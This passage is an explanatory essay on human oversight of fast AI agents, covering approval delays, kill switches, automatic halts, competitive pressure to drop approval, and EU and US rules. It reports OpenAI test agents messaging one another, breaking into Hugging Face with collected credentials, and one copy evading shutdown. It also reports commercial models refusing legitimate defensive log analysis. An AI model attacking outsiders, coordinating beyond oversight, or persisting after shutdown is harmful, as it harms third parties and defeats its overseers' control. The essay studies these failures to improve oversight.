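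Most of OpenAI's delay came from understanding what was happening and deciding what to do. It had an alert two weeks before the break-in, and its staff correctly traced the activity to the tests, but the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not yet appreciate that agents were passing messages to one another. When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that AI agents had attacked it, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face on 20 July to cancel some credentials they had collected. Hugging Face had already cancelled those credentials because the attacker had used them.

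AI can help people understand an incident faster. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI agents helped its staff analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The commercial models they tried first refused the work because their safety filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so the staff switched to an open model on their own computers. METR also relied on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long records, but the agents made mistakes that its researchers did not catch for some time. Since the incident, Hugging Face has changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes, on any day of the week.

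### Approving each action or approving a rule

Having a person approve every action beforehand can prevent harmful ones, but the time approval takes adds to the agent's reaction time. Suppose the owner of the kettle agent that reprices every 15 minutes needs an hour to confirm each price. If its hourly rival sets a price at noon, the agent's response takes effect at one o'clock, when the rival can change its price again, so the agent loses its speed advantage.

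The kettle agent has also lost its commitment, because the owner makes a new decision each time. In Brown and MacKay's main example, a firm with the agent's speed and full commitment earns 1.11, and a firm with neither earns 0.75. Prices would return to the competitive level, which would benefit customers, but the firm would lose about a third of its profit.

The owner can instead approve a pricing rule once a week and let the agent apply it. The agent still replies within 15 minutes, and the rival has to treat the rule as fixed because nobody revisits it for a week. Weekly approval is an ordinary and sensible way to supervise software, but it also commits the owner to the rule, which coercive pricing requires.

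The same choice affects deterrence. In the repeated game above, with a discount rate of 0.01 per second, punishment had to start within about 69 seconds to deter defection. An agent that replies in 2 seconds meets that limit, but misses it if its owner takes ten minutes to approve the reply. If the owner approves a rule of matching any defection in advance, the agent can respond in time.

However, the power to override a rule weakens the owner's commitment to it. A rival has less reason to trust or fear a rule that the owner can change as soon as that becomes profitable. The owner could limit the override to a full stop that returns the price to a fixed default. The rival would then know that the owner can use the override to halt a malfunctioning agent, but not to undercut the rival.

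A slow owner can help or hurt its agent in bargaining. The supplier's agent, which made counteroffers in 2 seconds to the buyer's 8, got 80% of the surplus. If its owner takes five minutes to approve each counteroffer, while both agents can still accept instantly, its share falls to under 3%. But if each side takes as long to accept an offer as to counter it, the owner's delay raises the supplier's share from 20% to 97%, because the buyer would have to wait five minutes for an answer to any counteroffer. The theory behind these figures is unreliable when a few minutes' delay hardly matters, but the second case resembles the familiar sales tactic of having to check with a manager.

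### Why competitors may both drop approval

Suppose two firms each earn 10 while people approve what their agents do. If one firm drops human approval, it gains 5 from being faster and its rival loses 5. If both drop it, neither is faster than the other, so the gains and losses cancel. A firm without human approval also expects to lose 2 to accidents. Each cell lists the row firm's profit, then the column firm's.

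| | Rival keeps approval | Rival drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep approval** | 10, 10 | 5, 13 |
| **Drop approval** | 13, 5 | 8, 8 |

Whatever the rival does, a firm earns 3 more by dropping approval. Both firms therefore drop it and earn 8 each, instead of the 10 each they would have earned if both had kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the high-frequency traders' decision to buy faster equipment.

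A firm gains $g$ by being the only fast one and loses $l$ by being the only slow one. Its expected accident costs, minus any wages it saves, are $c$. The dilemma exists only if $c$ is positive and less than both $g$ and $l$. If speed is worth only 1 to each firm, as it might be when they negotiate yearly contracts, a firm loses 1 by dropping approval whatever its rival does. Heavy liability has the same effect. If accidents cost a firm 6 instead of 2, it again earns 1 less without approval.

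Between these extremes, the outcome depends on the kind of competition. If $c$ is above $g$ but below $l$, each firm will keep approval if it is sure that the other does, so an inspector who could confirm this would be enough for both to keep it. In price competition, $l$ can be negative, because the slower firm may gain from its rival's speed, as in Brown and MacKay's 2023 model. Only one firm would then drop approval.

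If most of the harm falls on outsiders, $c$ may be close to zero or negative. The firms then have no dilemma, since both are happy to drop approval. Hugging Face was such an outsider, because it had no part in OpenAI's tests. Liability can raise $c$ by making the firm that runs the agents pay for the damage.

But liability works only if managers expect the accident. Knight had no automatic limit on its order program, even though it bore the whole $460 million loss itself. It had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks used test data to quote real prices. It fixed that fault without asking whether its other programs could also send mistaken orders.

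Rivals that deal with each other for years might both keep human approval of their agents' replies if each threatens to drop it once the other does. Each would have to be able to check whether the other still requires approval, and reply times are only partial evidence. A considered reply within two seconds at three in the morning shows that nobody approved it, but a slow reply may also have been sent without approval.

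The payoffs in the table are invented, and neither case shows a firm abandoning human approval because a competitor had done so. Knight's program sent millions of orders and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so approving every action was never practical for either firm.

### Limits, halts and kill switches

A person who tries to approve every action an agent proposes soon has too little time to review any of them well. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions in an eight-hour day, which leaves 29 seconds for each, and a reviewer who spends $t$ minutes on a harmful action has a $1 - e^{-t}$ chance of recognising it. The reviewer then catches 38% of the harmful actions. If only ten of the 1,000 could do serious damage, and the reviewer spends five minutes on each of those, the reviewer catches over 99% of the harmful actions among them in a total of 50 minutes.

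The owner has to know in advance which ten they are. Large payments and database deletions are easy to identify, but a lot of harm comes from actions that each look trivial. Each of Knight's orders was ordinary, so a rule that sent only large orders to a person would probably have let nearly all of them through.

A limit on the total caps this kind of harm. If the purchasing agent above has a budget of £300 that only a person can renew, the mistake costs at most £300, however long the owner takes to notice. A limit on the rate is weaker because the harm still grows with the delay. At £10 a minute, a delay of 50 minutes costs £500. Both kinds of limit also restrict legitimate work on a busy day, and a limit on one quantity doesn't prevent other kinds of harm. A spending limit would not have protected Hugging Face, but a limit on which computers the agents could contact might have, if it had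 held.

An automatic halt removes the person from the first three parts of the delay because someone decides in advance what counts as abnormal. The SEC suggested that Knight could have used one that compared the orders leaving the program with those that had entered it. The main drawback is false alarms, but 4,600 false halts, at $100,000 each in lost business, would have cost Knight only as much as it lost that morning. OpenAI already had an automatic reviewer in its commercial products but did not use it in these tests. When OpenAI later ran it on records of the break-in, it flagged many of the dangerous actions.

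A kill switch shortens only the last part of the delay, between deciding to stop a system and stopping it. It would have helped Knight, whose staff knew within minutes that something was badly wrong, but it would have done little for OpenAI before 20 July, because nobody there would have pressed it. The switch also has to reach every running copy. OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down everything that used the models' family. On 29 July, it found one more version still running.

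Stopping a system does not always make it safe. Knight still held billions of dollars in unwanted positions after its program stopped. A side that halts may also be exposed to a rival that keeps running, which is why the five-second pause during the flash crash applied to every trader. Rules that slow both sides equally, such as batch auctions, avoid that problem, but the interval would have to last minutes rather than a tenth of a second to give a person time to think.

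### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act covers all four parts of the delay without setting a time for any of them. Article 14, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires that the people overseeing a system the Act classes as high-risk be able to monitor it, detect anomalies, interpret and override its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

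These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act that July to postpone them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An agent that sets kettle prices is not on the high-risk list, and the Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

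Financial rules are more specific about time. The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, as adopted, requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once, block orders above preset limits, and generate alerts within five seconds of a problem. Knight lost an average of about $850,000 every five seconds. But the deadline covers only the alert, and Knight lost most of its money while people were already looking at the problem.

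Knight had broken a rule, in force since 2011, that required US brokers to have automatic limits. It agreed to pay $12 million in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under that rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what the accident had cost Knight, so it can have added little to the firm's reasons for being careful.

American policy on autonomous weapons is most permissive where human delay would cause the most deaths. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. It also exempts some defensive weapons from an extra review by senior officials, including supervised systems that protect crewed ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle.

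### When approval is only nominal

Many people think that a person should approve any grave act, such as killing someone, however fast the machine is. A person may have information that the system lacks, can refuse an order that the rules allow, and can be held responsible for the decision afterwards. The case is clearest for nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use them.

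The objection is that a person who gives approval within seconds may not really be making a decision. In the false-alarm example, a leader with only two minutes has to choose before the first check is finished, knowing only what the alarm indicates. People also tend to trust a system that has usually been right. This is called automation bias, and Article 14 requires providers to guard against it. Someone who approves everything the system proposes slows it down and takes the blame for its mistakes without preventing them.

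The value of a hurried review depends on how many mistakes it catches. Suppose one proposed action in 1,000 is wrong and would do £100,000 of damage, and the delay for each review costs £5. A reviewer who catches 38% of the wrong actions saves an average of £38 per action, far more than the delay costs. If automation bias cuts the share caught to 2%, the saving falls to £2, which is less than the delay costs. An employer can measure the share caught by occasionally inserting requests known to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers refuse.

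A low score is first a reason to give reviewers fewer requests and more time, and only then a reason to remove them. When a grave decision cannot safely wait, as with a missile approaching a ship, people can exercise more judgement by setting the rule in advance than by pressing a button in the last few seconds. For acts that cannot be undone and that no rule can foresee, such as starting a war, removing the need to hurry is safer. Schelling's force that can survive an attack removes that need by giving a leader time to refuse.
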